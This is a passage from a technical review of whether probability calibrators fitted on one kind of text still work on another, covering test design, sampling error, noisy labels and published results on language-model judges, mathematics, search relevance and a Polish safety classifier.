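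To measure the domain's effect, a team also has to label the source and target text for the same outcome. Suppose it instead fits a calibrator on whether encyclopedia sentences are true and tests it on whether roleplay lines are in character. As in the earlier example of two moderation policies, changing the label changes the correct probability for the same lines, so the test could find a large error or none, whatever the domain's effect. If the team needs both probabilities, it needs two calibrators.

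Some outcomes come with the source material and need no annotators. *PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows a model two turns of dialogue from a novel, script or video transcript and asks which of several characters spoke the second. The model gives a confidence for each candidate, and the original text determines the correct answer. A calibration test can use these answers as definite outcomes, though they don't measure whether a line is harmful or true.

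### Text that the model wrote itself

Logs from roleplay services are an obvious source of test data, and a model wrote much of the text in them. For a test of next-token probabilities, that can make the result meaningless. When a model samples at a temperature of 1, it picks each token with exactly the probability it assigns to it:

P(next token = v | context) = p(v | context), for every token v and every context.

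A model is perfectly calibrated by construction on text sampled from its own probabilities, whether that text is roleplay or an encyclopedia article. If the model gives "morning" a probability of 0.7, then "morning" comes next 70% of the time. Averaged over all contexts, the most probable token appears exactly as often as its probability implies. This is also true of an untrained network with random weights.

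If the service samples at a temperature other than 1, fitting a calibrator mostly recovers that setting. *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models* (Mikhaylovskiy, 2026) finds the temperature that makes a text most probable under a given model, which is the same calculation as fitting temperature scaling to the text's tokens. Mikhaylovskiy generated texts at temperatures from 0.001 to 2.4, then estimated each text's temperature with the model that had generated it. For most models, the estimate was close to the true setting except at very low and very high temperatures. Temperature scaling fitted to a log sampled at 0.7 would therefore return about 0.7, and a tester might wrongly conclude that the model is underconfident on roleplay. Discarding improbable tokens before sampling can also make the model look underconfident, because the remaining tokens appear more often than its raw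 probabilities imply.

Text from a different model carries no such guarantee, but it is not a substitute for human text either, because a token-level test on it largely measures how similar the two models are. In Mikhaylovskiy's tests, models from the same family often estimated each other's temperatures well. Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 tended to overestimate temperatures, and for some pairs, such as a small Gemma model applied to text from Qwen3-14B, the estimate was almost unrelated to the true value.

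Existing collections often mix text by people with text by language models. In HH-RLHF, a set of conversations between people and an AI assistant, a language model wrote the assistant's half. With Qwen3-14B as the reader, Mikhaylovskiy's average temperature was 1.01 for HH-RLHF, compared with 1.06 for Wikipedia text, 1.10 for jokes and 0.92 for Python code. Because the HH-RLHF figure covers both kinds of author, it doesn't isolate the effect of dialogue.

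Long machine-written conversations also drift away from human ones. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025), base models continued Wikipedia passages and human-written stories. Their next-token predictions became steadily less certain as the continuations grew, while their loss per token on the human originals stayed flat or fell slightly. Larger models drifted about as fast as smaller ones on both Wikipedia passages and stories.

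A token-level test should therefore use only turns that people wrote, which requires a record of who wrote each turn. A test of outcomes such as harm or truth can also use machine-written replies, because the labels come from outside the model. It needs to include them if the deployed system will score such replies.

### Fixing the set-up and splitting the data

The model, the prompt and the method of extracting the score should be identical in every domain. Wording alone can have a large effect on accuracy. *Typedbench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) asked typed-decision models to assign priorities to support tickets, with the same rule worded in several ways. The accuracy of Jev, the commercial model, ranged from 71% to 95% depending on the wording. If the roleplay prompt differs from the encyclopedia prompt, the effect of the wording can be mistaken for domain shift. A hosted model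 can also change between sessions without notice, so *Typedbench* reruns 200 fixed items at the start of each session and compares the answers with the last accepted run.

The team also needs a rule for replies that contain no usable score. Afrin and Shihab asked language-model judges to write a number, and one judge failed to in 21% of cases. They kept these replies and scored them 0.5. Dropping them would be riskier when comparing domains, because a model may fail to answer on different kinds of text in each domain.

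A model can score each turn of a conversation together with the turns before it, so one conversation yields many overlapping windows of text. Neighbouring windows share most of their text, so a random split by window puts much of the same text in both the fitting set and the test set. *The Neighbour's Label* (Amini, Chapariniya and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 78 studies of dialogue models that used overlapping windows. Four reported splitting by window, and 22 did not clearly report how they split their data.

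To measure the effect of leakage, Amini and colleagues deliberately leaked neighbouring examples into tests of models that predict the function of the next turn, such as a question or a confirmation. A model that copies a neighbouring example's label does better when the next turn repeats the previous function and worse when it changes. They saw this pattern in a word-based classifier on three collections, and in two 7-billion-parameter language models that received similar examples in their prompts. Because the gains and losses mostly cancelled out, the language models' overall accuracy changed by only −0.05 to +0.04.

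Those experiments did not involve calibrators, but a calibration test can go wrong in the same way if the scoring model learned from turns of the test conversations. A calibrator fitted on half the turns of a conversation can also look better on the other half than it would on a new conversation, because the two halves share characters, plot and players. The data should therefore be split by conversation before the conversations are cut into cases. Roleplay data may need to be split by larger units, such as all chats with one character or all chats by one user. Amini and colleagues kept each series of meetings with the same participants together when they split a collection of business meetings.

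Even when the data is split by conversation, copies of the same conversation can end up in both the training and test sets. *Information-Matched Auditing of Conversational Emotion-Shift Forecasting* (2026) reports that 134 of the 1,000 test dialogues in DailyDialog, a widely used set of everyday conversations, are exact copies of training dialogues. Removing duplicate conversations before splitting avoids this.

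The choice of cases must not depend on the scores under test, which rules out many benchmarks that keep only hard examples. Zhou and colleagues dropped every case in which one model, Qwen-max, gave the correct character a confidence above 50%. This filter and another for short replies cut more than 110,000 cases to 28,565. A calibration test on the remaining cases would therefore show that Qwen-max is never right when its confidence is above 50%, however well calibrated it was on the original cases. They acknowledge that the confidence filter may introduce bias. It does little harm to their comparison of models with people, but it makes the set unsuitable for judging a calibrator.

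Finally, each domain needs separate conversations for fitting and for testing. If the team also uses some target labels to predict whether the transfer will work, those have to be separate too. Afrin and Shihab correlated the accuracy gap between two domains with the change in Brier score from a transferred Platt calibrator. The correlation was 0.25 with separate labels for the two quantities, and would have been 0.44 with the same labels for both.

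### The transfer matrix

The basic experiment is to fit one calibrator on each domain and score it on the held-out conversations of every domain. On each target domain, the transferred calibrator should be compared with the raw scores, a calibrator fitted on the target itself, and a predictor that always returns the target's base rate. The raw scores show whether the transfer helps, and the target-fitted calibrator shows how much better one could do with labels from the target. The target-fitted calibrator should use no more labels than the team could collect in practice. The base-rate predictor shows whether the scores are worth using.

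The following example is invented, and simple enough to check by hand. A model gives every passage a score of either 0.6 or 0.9.

| Domain | Share scored 0.9 | Positive rate at 0.9 | Positive rate at 0.6 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia | 80% | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Dialogue | 60% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Roleplay | 50% | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

With unlimited data, the calibrator for each domain replaces the two scores with that domain's two rates. The next table gives the Brier score for each combination, with the ECE in brackets. Lower is better for both.

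| Invented example | Tested on encyclopedia | Tested on dialogue | Tested on roleplay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 0.154 (0.050) | 0.230 (0.130) | 0.320 (0.250) |
| Fitted on encyclopedia | 0.152 (0) | 0.220 (0.080) | 0.298 (0.200) |
| Fitted on dialogue | 0.160 (0.090) | 0.213 (0) | 0.269 (0.125) |
| Fitted on roleplay | 0.226 (0.260) | 0.238 (0.140) | 0.248 (0) |
| Constant base rate | 0.166 (0) | 0.228 (0) | 0.250 (0) |

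The calibrator fitted on encyclopedia text has little to correct on that text, lowering the Brier score only from 0.154 to 0.152. On dialogue, it lowers the score from 0.230 to 0.220, which is 60% of the improvement from refitting on dialogue (0.230 to 0.213). On roleplay, it achieves only 31% of the improvement from refitting. It lowers a confidence of 0.9 to 0.85 there, but the model is right on only 55% of those predictions, so most of the overconfidence remains.

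The dialogue calibrator makes the encyclopedia scores worse (0.160 against 0.154) because it lowers 0.9 to 0.75 where 0.85 is correct. On dialogue it reaches 0.213, the best possible result for these scores. On roleplay it achieves 71% of the possible improvement, far more than the encyclopedia calibrator. But both calibrators do worse on roleplay than always predicting 50%, which scores 0.250, although they would look useful if compared only with the raw scores.

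The roleplay calibrator raises the Brier score in both other domains. On the encyclopedia, it replaces good scores with 0.55 and 0.45, which raises the Brier score from 0.154 to 0.226. On dialogue, the increase is small, from 0.230 to 0.238, because the calibrator replaces overconfidence with underconfidence of about the same size. On roleplay itself, it brings the ECE to zero but barely beats the constant predictor, with a Brier score of 0.248 against 0.250. The model hardly separates positives from negatives in roleplay (AUROC 0.55), and a calibrator cannot add information that the scores lack.

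Three of the six transfers are worse than the raw scores, so the harm rate is 50%. Six transfers with one model are too few to say much about transfer in general. Afrin and Shihab tested 448 transfers in their main experiment, but with only eight judges and eight domains, so they computed their intervals by resampling judges and domains instead of treating the transfers as independent.

### Sampling error and the floor under ECE

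In a real test, each cell of the matrix comes from a finite number of conversations, so it needs an interval. Turns from one conversation tend to be right or wrong together, so the interval has to reflect the number of conversations. A bootstrap does this by drawing whole conversations at random with replacement, recomputing the result, and repeating perhaps 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. A comparison of two calibrators uses the same draws for both and takes the difference between their results each time.

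Treating related decisions as independent can make the standard error far too small. *Chinese Decision* (Yan and Guo, 2026) tested a family of Chinese typed-decision models on a benchmark that often derives several questions from one source record. In the general domain, treating all 96,922 decisions as independent gave a standard error of 0.14 percentage points for accuracy. Resampling whole records gave 0.59 to 0.65 points, over four times as much, so the decisions gave only about as much precision as 5,000 independent ones. Scoring 50 turns from one chat could create the same problem.

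These intervals account only for random variation in the test set. The calibrator also depends on which conversations it was fitted on, so the team should repeat the whole procedure with several random splits, as Afrin and Shihab did with ten.

ECE has a further problem in small samples, because even a perfectly calibrated model has an ECE above zero. By chance, the share of positives in a bin usually misses the true rate by a little, and ECE counts every miss as error. For M equally full bins and n independent cases with probabilities near p, the expected ECE of a perfect model is roughly

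0.8 · √(p(1 − p) · M / n).

With ten bins, this is about 0.06 for 300 cases and 0.02 for 3,000. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) shows that the bias is greatest when the true error is smallest. This is a problem for testing calibrators, because they are meant to make the error small.

Simulation gives the ECE floor for the model's actual confidences. Sharma and colleagues keep those confidences and replace the real outcomes with random ones, so that a case with confidence 0.8 comes out correct with probability 0.8. This makes the simulated model perfectly calibrated. They draw the outcomes 200 times, compute the ECE each time with the usual bins, and take the average as the floor. Dividing the real ECE by this floor gives a ratio of about 1 for a calibrated model, though chance alone can push it to about 1.5.

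With 500 items, their floors ranged from 0.002, for a question that a model answered with near certainty, to 0.049, for one where it spread its probability widely. An ECE of 0.04 would be pure noise if the floor were 0.049, but twenty times the floor if it were 0.002. Each cell of a transfer matrix therefore needs its own simulation. A calibrator that moves scores towards 0.5 raises the floor, and its ECE can look worse for that reason alone. The simulation draws each case independently, so if errors cluster within conversations, the real floor is higher than the simulated one.

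Bootstrap intervals for a single ECE are also unreliable, because resampling adds noise and pushes the estimate up. Yan and Guo interpret these intervals only for differences between two models on the same draws. *V-ECE* (2026) proposes an estimator that tends to underestimate the error instead. It fits a recalibration function on one part of the data and measures how much that function lowers the loss on another part. A poorly fitted function can only make the estimated error smaller. If both the usual ECE and this estimate are large, noise is an unlikely explanation.

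### Errors that pooling hides

ECE over a whole test set can be low even when every part of the set has substantial errors. Yan and Guo fitted one temperature, 1.108, to their smallest model and compared its ECE before and after.

| Domain | ECE without calibration | ECE with one shared temperature |
|---|---|---|
| General | 3.03% | 1.69% |
| Medical | 0.17% | 1.13% |
| Legal | 5.70% | 4.03% |
| Finance | 1.50% | 3.06% |
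| All decisions pooled | 1.07% | 0.28% |

Calibration nearly eliminated the pooled error, but it doubled the error for finance and made the medical error more than six times as large. Before calibration, the model was overconfident by 3.0 points on general questions and about right on medical ones. The shared temperature lowered confidence in every domain, which left the model overconfident by 1.4 points on general questions and underconfident by 1.1 on medical ones. These two errors cancel when both kinds of question fall in the same bin. The average of the four domain errors, weighted by the number of decisions, is about 1.4%, five times the pooled error.

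An average can also hide large errors within a domain. Yan and Guo's largest decision-only model has an ECE of 2.9% on general questions, but 22.6% on one source of those questions, a product catalogue. A single figure for roleplay could likewise hide differences between romance, horror and comedy, or between the first message and the hundredth turn. The test should report results for each subgroup the team can name in advance, including the signed difference between mean confidence and accuracy, which shows whether confidence is too high or too low. To find other subgroups, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's method learns which texts have similar errors and averages the difference between outcome and score among them. On their synthetic data with three hidden clusters, the estimated errors correlated at 0.95 with the true ones.

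### Noisy labels and labels made by language models

Label errors can make a good calibrator look bad. Suppose annotators randomly give the wrong label to a share ε of the cases with two possible outcomes. A true positive rate r then appears as

r′ = (1 − ε) · r + ε · (1 − r).

When 10% of labels are wrong (ε = 0.1), a true rate of 0.95 appears as 0.86, so a perfectly calibrated confidence of 0.95 looks 9 points too high. If the encyclopedia labels are clean and the roleplay labels have this error rate, the model will appear miscalibrated on roleplay even when it is equally well calibrated on both. A calibrator fitted on the noisy labels will lower confidence that was correct.

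If ε is known, one can solve the equation for r. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) applies this idea to any number of options and needs only the average noise in each bin to correct the ECE. The method assumes that wrong labels fall at random among the other options. That is probably false in roleplay, because annotators are most likely to err on sarcasm, threats between characters and other lines that are hard to read. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) instead uses repeated annotations to estimate a separate set of error rates for each annotator. It also reports that the choice of human labels can reverse the conclusion about a calibrator, and that fitting to agreement among annotators can worsen calibration on the true labels. A team should therefore keep every annotator's label, not just the majority vote.

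ECE may fail to reveal the damage from noisy labels. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) describes models whose training and calibration labels were deliberately corrupted. With clean labels, the model was overconfident, with mean confidence 6.6 points above accuracy and an ECE of 7.0%. With 10% random errors, it was underconfident, with mean confidence 4.6 points below accuracy, but the ECE was still 6.4%. Confidence fell below accuracy in all four noisy settings, though each had only one training run.

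Labelling thousands of roleplay turns by hand is expensive, so many teams will want a language model to do it, but the evidence on whether it can is mixed. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, which filtered out the easy cases, the best model of mid-2025 identified the speaker in about 69% of cases, against 90.8% for people. Newer models may do better. *TRACE Bench* (2026) notes that agreement between roleplay judges and people depends on the task, the prompt and how the quality being judged is defined.

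*From Facts to Insights* (2026) offers more favourable evidence. GPT-5.1's ratings of role-playing agents correlated at 0.82 and 0.84 with those of two human annotators, whose ratings correlated at 0.88 with each other. In *Collaborative Multi-Agent Scripts Generation for Enhancing Imperfect-Information Reasoning in Murder Mystery Games* (2026), the average scores from three model judges also ranked answers much as people did, and most of the average roleplay ratings were within one or two points of the human ratings.

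Such figures support using model judges to compare systems, but a calibration test also depends on the absolute level of their ratings. A judge that rates every reply one point higher than people do correlates perfectly with them. But if a rating of 4 or more counts as positive, it labels too many replies positive, and every calibrator fitted on its labels will give probabilities that are too high. The team needs to measure the judge's false positive and false negative rates against human labels on a random sample from every domain, because a judge that is accurate on encyclopedia text may not be on roleplay. The judge also should not be the model under test or a closely related model. If both misread the same villain as sincere, the judge's label will match the model's mistaken score, and the model will look calibrated on lines it misunderstands.

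## What tests between kinds of written text show

Researchers have run simpler versions of this test between kinds of written text since at least 2020. In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (2020), Desai and Durrett trained the early pretrained language models BERT and RoBERTa on one dataset for each of three tasks and tested them on another. For example, a model trained to spot paraphrases among Quora questions was tested on Twitter posts. On the new data, the pretrained models' calibration error was up to 3.5 times lower than that of older models. Temperature scaling reduced the error further on the original data, and label smoothing, which slightly softens the training labels, helped on the new data. In *An Overview of Uncertainty Calibration for Text Classification and the Role of Distillation* (2021), Guo, Pasunuru and Bansal compared recalibration methods for text classifiers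 and found that many fine-tuned models were poorly calibrated, especially on text from other domains.

### Language-model judges on eight tasks

Afrin and Shihab ran the largest direct test of transfer so far, using language models as judges. Each judge receives a question, a reference answer and a small model's answer, and writes a number between 0 and 1 for how correct the small model's answer is. The eight tasks include school mathematics, reading comprehension, programming and questions about common misconceptions. One task involves dialogue, but the judges mark summaries of the chats.

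The main experiment used eight open judges with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The researchers fitted each calibrator on 24 answers from one task and tested it on 24 answers from each of the other seven, for a total of 448 transfers. The harm rates in the table are based on the Brier score. Each method's average Brier score is the raw average of 0.414 plus the method's reported change.

| Calibrator | Fitted on | Average Brier score | Harm rate | Harm rate on a second model's answers |
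|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw scores) | – | 0.414 | – | – |
| Temperature | 24 source answers | 0.267 | 13% | 8% |
| Platt | 24 source answers | 0.362 | 34% | 24% |
| Beta | 24 source answers | 0.368 | 34% | 25% |
| Isotonic | 24 source answers | 0.336 | 33% | 22% |
| Temperature | 168 answers from all seven other tasks | 0.251 | 17% | 9% |
| Platt with importance weights | 24 source answers | 0.362 | 34% | 23% |
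| Platt with label-shift correction | 24 source answers | 0.437 | 49% | 59% |
| Temperature | 16 target answers | 0.243 | 9% | 5% |
| Platt | 16 target answers | 0.278 | 12% | 11% |

Beta calibration, a three-parameter relative of Platt scaling, did harm in about a third of the transfers, as did Platt scaling and isotonic regression. Temperature scaling did harm in 13%, or in 9% when fitted on 16 labelled answers from the target task. That difference is well within the margin of error, since the 95% intervals are 2% to 26% and 0% to 24%.

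The raw scores are easy to improve on, however, because they are much worse than the Brier score of 0.25 that comes from always answering 0.5. On average, none of the calibrators fitted on other tasks beats 0.25, and temperature scaling with target labels beats it by only 0.007. The judges also ranked answers poorly, with an average AUROC of 0.61, so a calibrator could help most by removing false confidence.

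Temperature scaling can flatten scores with little risk, because with two outcomes a high temperature moves every score towards 0.5 but never past it. Platt scaling can move scores past 0.5, and when its fit is nearly flat, it gives every target answer a probability roughly equal to the accuracy on the source task. If 90% of the source answers were correct but only 30% of the target answers are, giving every target answer 0.9 produces a Brier score of 0.57, more than twice the 0.25 from always giving 0.5.

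Stronger judges have better raw scores, so a bad calibrator can worsen them more. Afrin and Shihab repeated the test with four judges of 7 to 9 billion parameters and with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading commercial model of 2025.

| Judges | Raw Brier score | Platt fitted on another task | Platt fitted on 16 target answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight small judges | 0.414 | 0.362 | 0.278 |
| Four judges of 7–9 billion parameters | 0.299 | 0.317 | 0.181 |
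| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.232 | 0.284 | 0.180 |

Source-fitted Platt scaling was harmful on average for both stronger groups, the four mid-sized judges and Sonnet, with a harm rate of 55% for the mid-sized judges. Sixteen target labels improved the scores in both groups and did no harm in any of Sonnet's 56 transfers. Because Sonnet is a single judge with so few transfers, the researchers call the trend suggestive. If the trend holds, source-fitted Platt scaling would work less well with current models than the main result for small judges suggests.

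The table also shows why the lack of overlap between tasks made importance weighting useless. To compute the weights, Afrin and Shihab trained a classifier to tell source questions from target questions by their words, and in the median case it separated them perfectly. All 24 source questions then received nearly the same weight, so the weighted fit was almost identical to the ordinary one. The code does work on artificial data where weighting ought to help, lowering the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256, about as far as the exact weights did. The label-shift correction also worked on artificial data with a pure label shift, but on the real tasks it was the only method that made the average Brier score worse.

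The raw Brier score on 16 target labels helped somewhat in predicting which transfers would fail, since a high raw error tended to go with a high error after calibration for both sets of answers. The accuracy gap between tasks was a poor predictor. Its correlation with the change in Brier score was only 0.25 in the main experiment and 0.09 on the second model's answers. The researchers also turned their lower bound on calibration error into a statistical test that rejects a calibrator when its error must exceed 0.10. In simulations, the test detected no bad calibrators with 256 labels per domain and 13% of them with 1,024.

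These results come from only 40 questions per task. With 24 test answers, two calibrators with the same true error will often score differently by chance, so results for individual pairs of tasks mean little. Even perfectly calibrated scores near 0.5 would show an average expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.16 when 24 answers are divided into four bins. The averages across tasks are more reliable. In every one of ten splits of the questions, temperature scaling fitted on another task lowered the average Brier score by at least 0.125, while Platt scaling never lowered it by more than 0.060. The labels for two of the eight tasks are also approximate, because a small language model decided the borderline cases.

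### From easy problems to hard ones

Those judges made large errors of many kinds. The mathematics tests by Ma and colleagues are simpler to interpret, because the models were overconfident on both datasets and differed mainly in how much. Suppose that a model's confidence exceeds its accuracy by b_source on the source text and by b_target on the target, and that the calibrator simply subtracts b_source from every confidence. The error left on the target is then

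|b_target − b_source|.

The transfer helps if this is smaller than b_target, which happens when b_source is positive and less than twice b_target. A calibrator that corrects too little always helps, but one that corrects more than twice as much as needed makes the scores worse.

The rule comes close to what Ma and colleagues measured, even though real calibrators do not subtract a constant. Their measurements used the answer-token confidence of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B on GSM8K and the harder GSMHard. Nearly all of the raw error is overconfidence, so raw ECE can be used to estimate b.

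| Model and direction | Raw ECE on source | Raw ECE on target | Error predicted by the rule | ECE with isotonic | ECE with temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, easier to harder | 0.166 | 0.622 | 0.456 | 0.413 | 0.539 |
| Llama, harder to easier | 0.622 | 0.166 | 0.456 | 0.355 | 0.379 |
| Qwen, easier to harder | 0.062 | 0.298 | 0.236 | 0.264 | 0.244 |
| Qwen, harder to easier | 0.298 | 0.062 | 0.236 | 0.304 | 0.051 |

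The rule correctly predicts whether calibration helps or hurts in seven of the eight cases. The exception is the temperature that Ma and colleagues fitted to Qwen on the harder problems, which slightly improved calibration on the easier ones. Nearly all of Qwen's raw confidences are close to 1, so isotonic regression could do little more than replace them with the model's accuracy on the harder set, even on easier problems. A temperature acts on the logits, which can still differ between answers whose probabilities all look like 1, so it probably left the confidences of the more certain answers to easy problems almost unchanged.

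On the harder set, refitting the calibrator worked far better than transferring it for both Qwen and Llama. An isotonic calibrator fitted on that set lowered Qwen's ECE to 0.077.

A temperature fitted to one model can also fail badly on another. Ma and colleagues applied the temperature that suited Qwen on GSM8K, 3.90, to Llama on the same problems, where the right value was 1.82. Llama's ECE rose from 0.166 to 0.824. Llama solves 82% of these problems, so an ECE that high means its confidence had fallen almost to zero. This is probably because the temperature acts on a choice among the whole vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens. Extreme softening spreads the probability almost evenly across all of them, which leaves each token with close to zero rather than the 0.5 it would have if there were only two options.

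### Three datasets with the same kind of error

The most favourable results come from *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, which reports tests of five open models on multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), reading comprehension (SQuAD 2.0) and questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). The researchers fitted Platt scaling on 30% of one dataset and applied it to all three. They tried three confidence signals: how confident the answer sounds, the probability of its tokens, and how many of 20 sampled answers share its meaning. The table shows how much calibration lowered the error for the third signal, averaged over the five models.

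| Fitted on | Tested on MMLU | Tested on SQuAD 2.0 | Tested on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 50% | 31% | 34% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 30% | 59% | 50% |
| TruthfulQA | 62% | 57% | 45% |

All 18 transfers between datasets, six for each signal, lowered the average error by between 12% and 62%. But the models were overconfident on every dataset, so no calibrator was tested on text where they were underconfident. According to the paper, transfer depends on the errors having the same direction. The amount of overconfidence was also similar across datasets. For agreement among sampled answers, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.18 on MMLU and by 0.33 on the other two datasets, so even the strongest correction was less than twice what MMLU needed.

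The rule fails for the first signal, how confident an answer sounds to a reader. This confidence was only 0.05 too high on MMLU, against 0.29 and 0.36 on the other datasets, so calibrators fitted on those datasets should have overcorrected badly. They still lowered the error by about a fifth. This may have to do with how the researchers measured the error. A language model rewrote each answer with hedging phrases to match its calibrated confidence, and three other models then rated how confident the new wording sounded. The reported errors were calculated from those ratings, which can differ from the numbers that Platt scaling produced.

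In five of the 18 cases, a calibrator from another dataset beat the target's own. The paper's explanation is that the target's own error was too small to learn from. This doesn't fit the calibration errors well, because the target's own calibrator corrected the smallest error, 0.05 on MMLU, better than calibrators from other datasets did. The explanation fits better with the paper's second measure, which also penalises confident wrong answers.

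### New questions about familiar text

A calibrator can fail after a much smaller change. *ufakzeka-karar* (Teke, 2026) describes a Turkish typed-decision model that answers questions about texts such as customer-support messages. Teke fitted one temperature for each type of question (1.23 for multiple choice, 1.40 for yes or no and 1.05 for ratings) and tested the model on 2,311 cases built from four support questions absent from its training data. The temperatures raised the calibration error from 0.027 to 0.045. On a separate development set of 255 support questions, they lowered it from 0.051 to 0.034.

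The raw error on the unseen questions was already small, so the correction was probably too large. Teke likewise suggests that temperatures fitted on mildly overconfident data were too strong for questions at a different level of confidence. There are no uncertainty intervals for these changes.

The released model uses a single temperature of 1.26, which raised the error on the same cases from 0.036 to 0.064. By then the four questions were part of its training data, so this was no longer a test on unseen questions. Across the whole benchmark, which also covers moderation, court cases and attacks on AI systems, the released model remained somewhat overconfident even after scaling, so a temperature that was too high for the support questions was still too low overall.

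### Search results from new collections

Relevance scorers estimate the probability that a passage answers a search query. In *Beyond Ranking*, Zhuang, Ma and colleagues (2026) fitted Platt scaling to several of them on 2,257 query-passage pairs from the 2019 edition of TREC Deep Learning, an annual search evaluation in which people grade the passages. They then applied the calibrators unchanged to the 2020 edition, which uses the same collection; the 2021 edition, which uses a new one; and four collections from other domains, including news and COVID-19 research. The table gives Brier scores before and after calibration.

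| Model | 2020, same collection | 2021, new collection | Average of four other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.185 → 0.123 | 0.213 → 0.147 | 0.197 → 0.214 |
| FLAN-UL2 | 0.186 → 0.133 | 0.237 → 0.171 | 0.177 → 0.199 |
| MiniLM | 0.403 → 0.145 | 0.476 → 0.188 | 0.241 → 0.217 |
| bge-reranker | 0.199 → 0.128 | 0.280 → 0.177 | 0.215 → 0.216 |
| monoT5 | 0.234 → 0.143 | 0.327 → 0.193 | 0.204 → 0.175 |

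The calibrators worked on the later editions for every model. On the 2021 edition, only 66% of the passages that Jev scored above 0.9 were relevant. Calibration lowered Jev's ECE from 0.211 to 0.100, which is still considerable. Zhuang and colleagues do not report a calibrator fitted on the 2021 labels, so we can't tell how much of the remaining error refitting would have removed.

The results in the other domains are mixed, but the labelling rule changed along with the text. In the TREC Deep Learning editions, a passage counts as relevant at grade 2 or above, while in the other four collections grade 1 is enough. As with the two moderation policies, the new rule alone makes the old calibrator wrong (here, its probabilities are too low), so some of the apparent domain effect may come from the labels.

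Calibration lowered Jev's average log loss in these domains from 1.044 to 0.654 but worsened its Brier score and ECE. The results probably differ because Jev often returns probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. On the 2021 edition it did so for 1,006 of 2,786 pairs, and 158 of those answers were wrong. Zhuang and colleagues clip probabilities at one in a million, so each of these mistakes has a log loss of 13.8. Together they account for 0.78 of Jev's raw log loss of 1.315. Almost any calibrator that moves scores away from 0 and 1 would lower log loss a great deal, even if its probabilities were otherwise poor.

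### A refit described as a transfer

Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) report in *Baszta* that temperature scaling transfers to new text but Platt scaling and isotonic regression do not. Baszta is a Polish safety classifier that checks messages for hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. The new text is Gadzi Język, 520 prompts that mostly ask an AI system for help with something illegal. An early version of the classifier gave real crime prompts an average probability of 0.83 on its validation data but 0.19 on Gadzi Język.

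In that comparison, Górski and colleagues fitted Platt scaling and isotonic regression on validation data from the source, but they fitted the temperatures on 172 labelled prompts from Gadzi Język and tested them on the other 348. Because the temperatures were refitted on Gadzi Język, their results don't show whether a temperature from one domain works in another. They also used an earlier version of the classifier for Platt scaling and isotonic regression than for the temperatures, and they chose new decision thresholds only alongside the temperatures.

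The main measure was macro F1, which combines precision and recall and averages the result over the five categories. With new thresholds alone it rose from 0.493 to 0.603, and with temperatures as well it reached 0.699. Yet a temperature keeps scores in the same order. Flagging messages with σ(z/T) ≥ t is the same as flagging those with z ≥ T·ln(t / (1 − t)), so a suitable threshold on the raw scores would flag exactly the same messages. The extra gain must come from the threshold search, for example because its grid was too coarse for very low scores.

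Calibration changed little. Across all 520 prompts, the temperatures lowered the average Brier score from 0.075 to 0.068 but raised the ECE from 0.092 to 0.107.

The refit also depended on an unusual sample, in which 505 of the 520 prompts count as crime and none is entirely safe. As a result, the fitted temperature and threshold for crime flagged every safe message in a separate test. Górski and colleagues then refitted both on balanced validation data from the source, which reduced false alarms on safe text to 5.5%. Applying those settings to Gadzi Język does test transfer, and the macro F1 was 0.496, almost the same as the 0.493 without calibration. The first figure covers all 520 prompts, and the second covers the 348 test prompts.

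### Whether simpler calibrators transfer better

Calibrators with fewer parameters did not always transfer better. In the tests of language-model judges, the single temperature beat Platt scaling, which has two parameters, and beta calibration, which has three, but isotonic regression, the most flexible of the four, came second. For the mathematics problems, the calibrator that Ma and colleagues label "Platt" is a single temperature when applied to answer-token confidence. It did worse than isotonic regression in both of Llama's transfers and better in both of Qwen's. The Turkish model's temperatures failed on unseen questions about familiar text, while Platt scaling, with its two parameters, still worked on a new search collection.

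How each calibrator fails explains more of these results. Temperature scaling on a two-way score can at worst remove all confidence or, if the temperature is below 1, exaggerate it. Removing confidence helped the small judges, whose raw scores were worse than a constant 0.5, but it would hurt a model that was already well calibrated. Platt scaling and isotonic regression can carry the accuracy on the source text over to the target text, which does the most damage when the scores contain little information and the two accuracies are far apart. Temperature scaling loses its relative safety when the choice is among thousands of tokens.

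Transfer also depends on the confidence signal. Agreement among sampled answers transferred best in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, perhaps because it already follows accuracy fairly closely. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) found that agreement followed accuracy across 36 combinations of models and datasets in mathematics and question answering. This relation fails when a model makes the same mistake every time, because agreement is then perfect even though the answer is wrong.

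The change in the model's error is a more reliable sign of whether a calibrator will transfer than the amount of change in the text. Merely asking new questions about ordinary support messages worsened the Turkish model's calibration, whereas calibrators transferred successfully between exam questions and reading comprehension because the models were overconfident on both. A developer who wants to know whether a calibrator will transfer should therefore estimate the signed gap between confidence and accuracy on labelled target text. If that gap has the opposite sign from the source's, or is less than half as large, the calibrator will probably make calibration worse.

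## What tests on dialogue show

Moving a calibrator from ordinary text to dialogue usually changes three things at once. The text covers different topics than exams and encyclopedias do. The input format is different because the model answers at the end of a conversation that includes its own earlier replies. The model is often different too, because chat services run models that their developers have trained further on human preferences. If a calibrator fitted on a base model answering exam questions fails on a chat model in mid-conversation, researchers can't tell which change caused the failure.

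A better test changes one thing at a time. The team could give the chat model the same exam questions first on their own, then at the end of a conversation, and then move on to real chats. Published studies each cover part of this sequence.

### What preference training does to calibration

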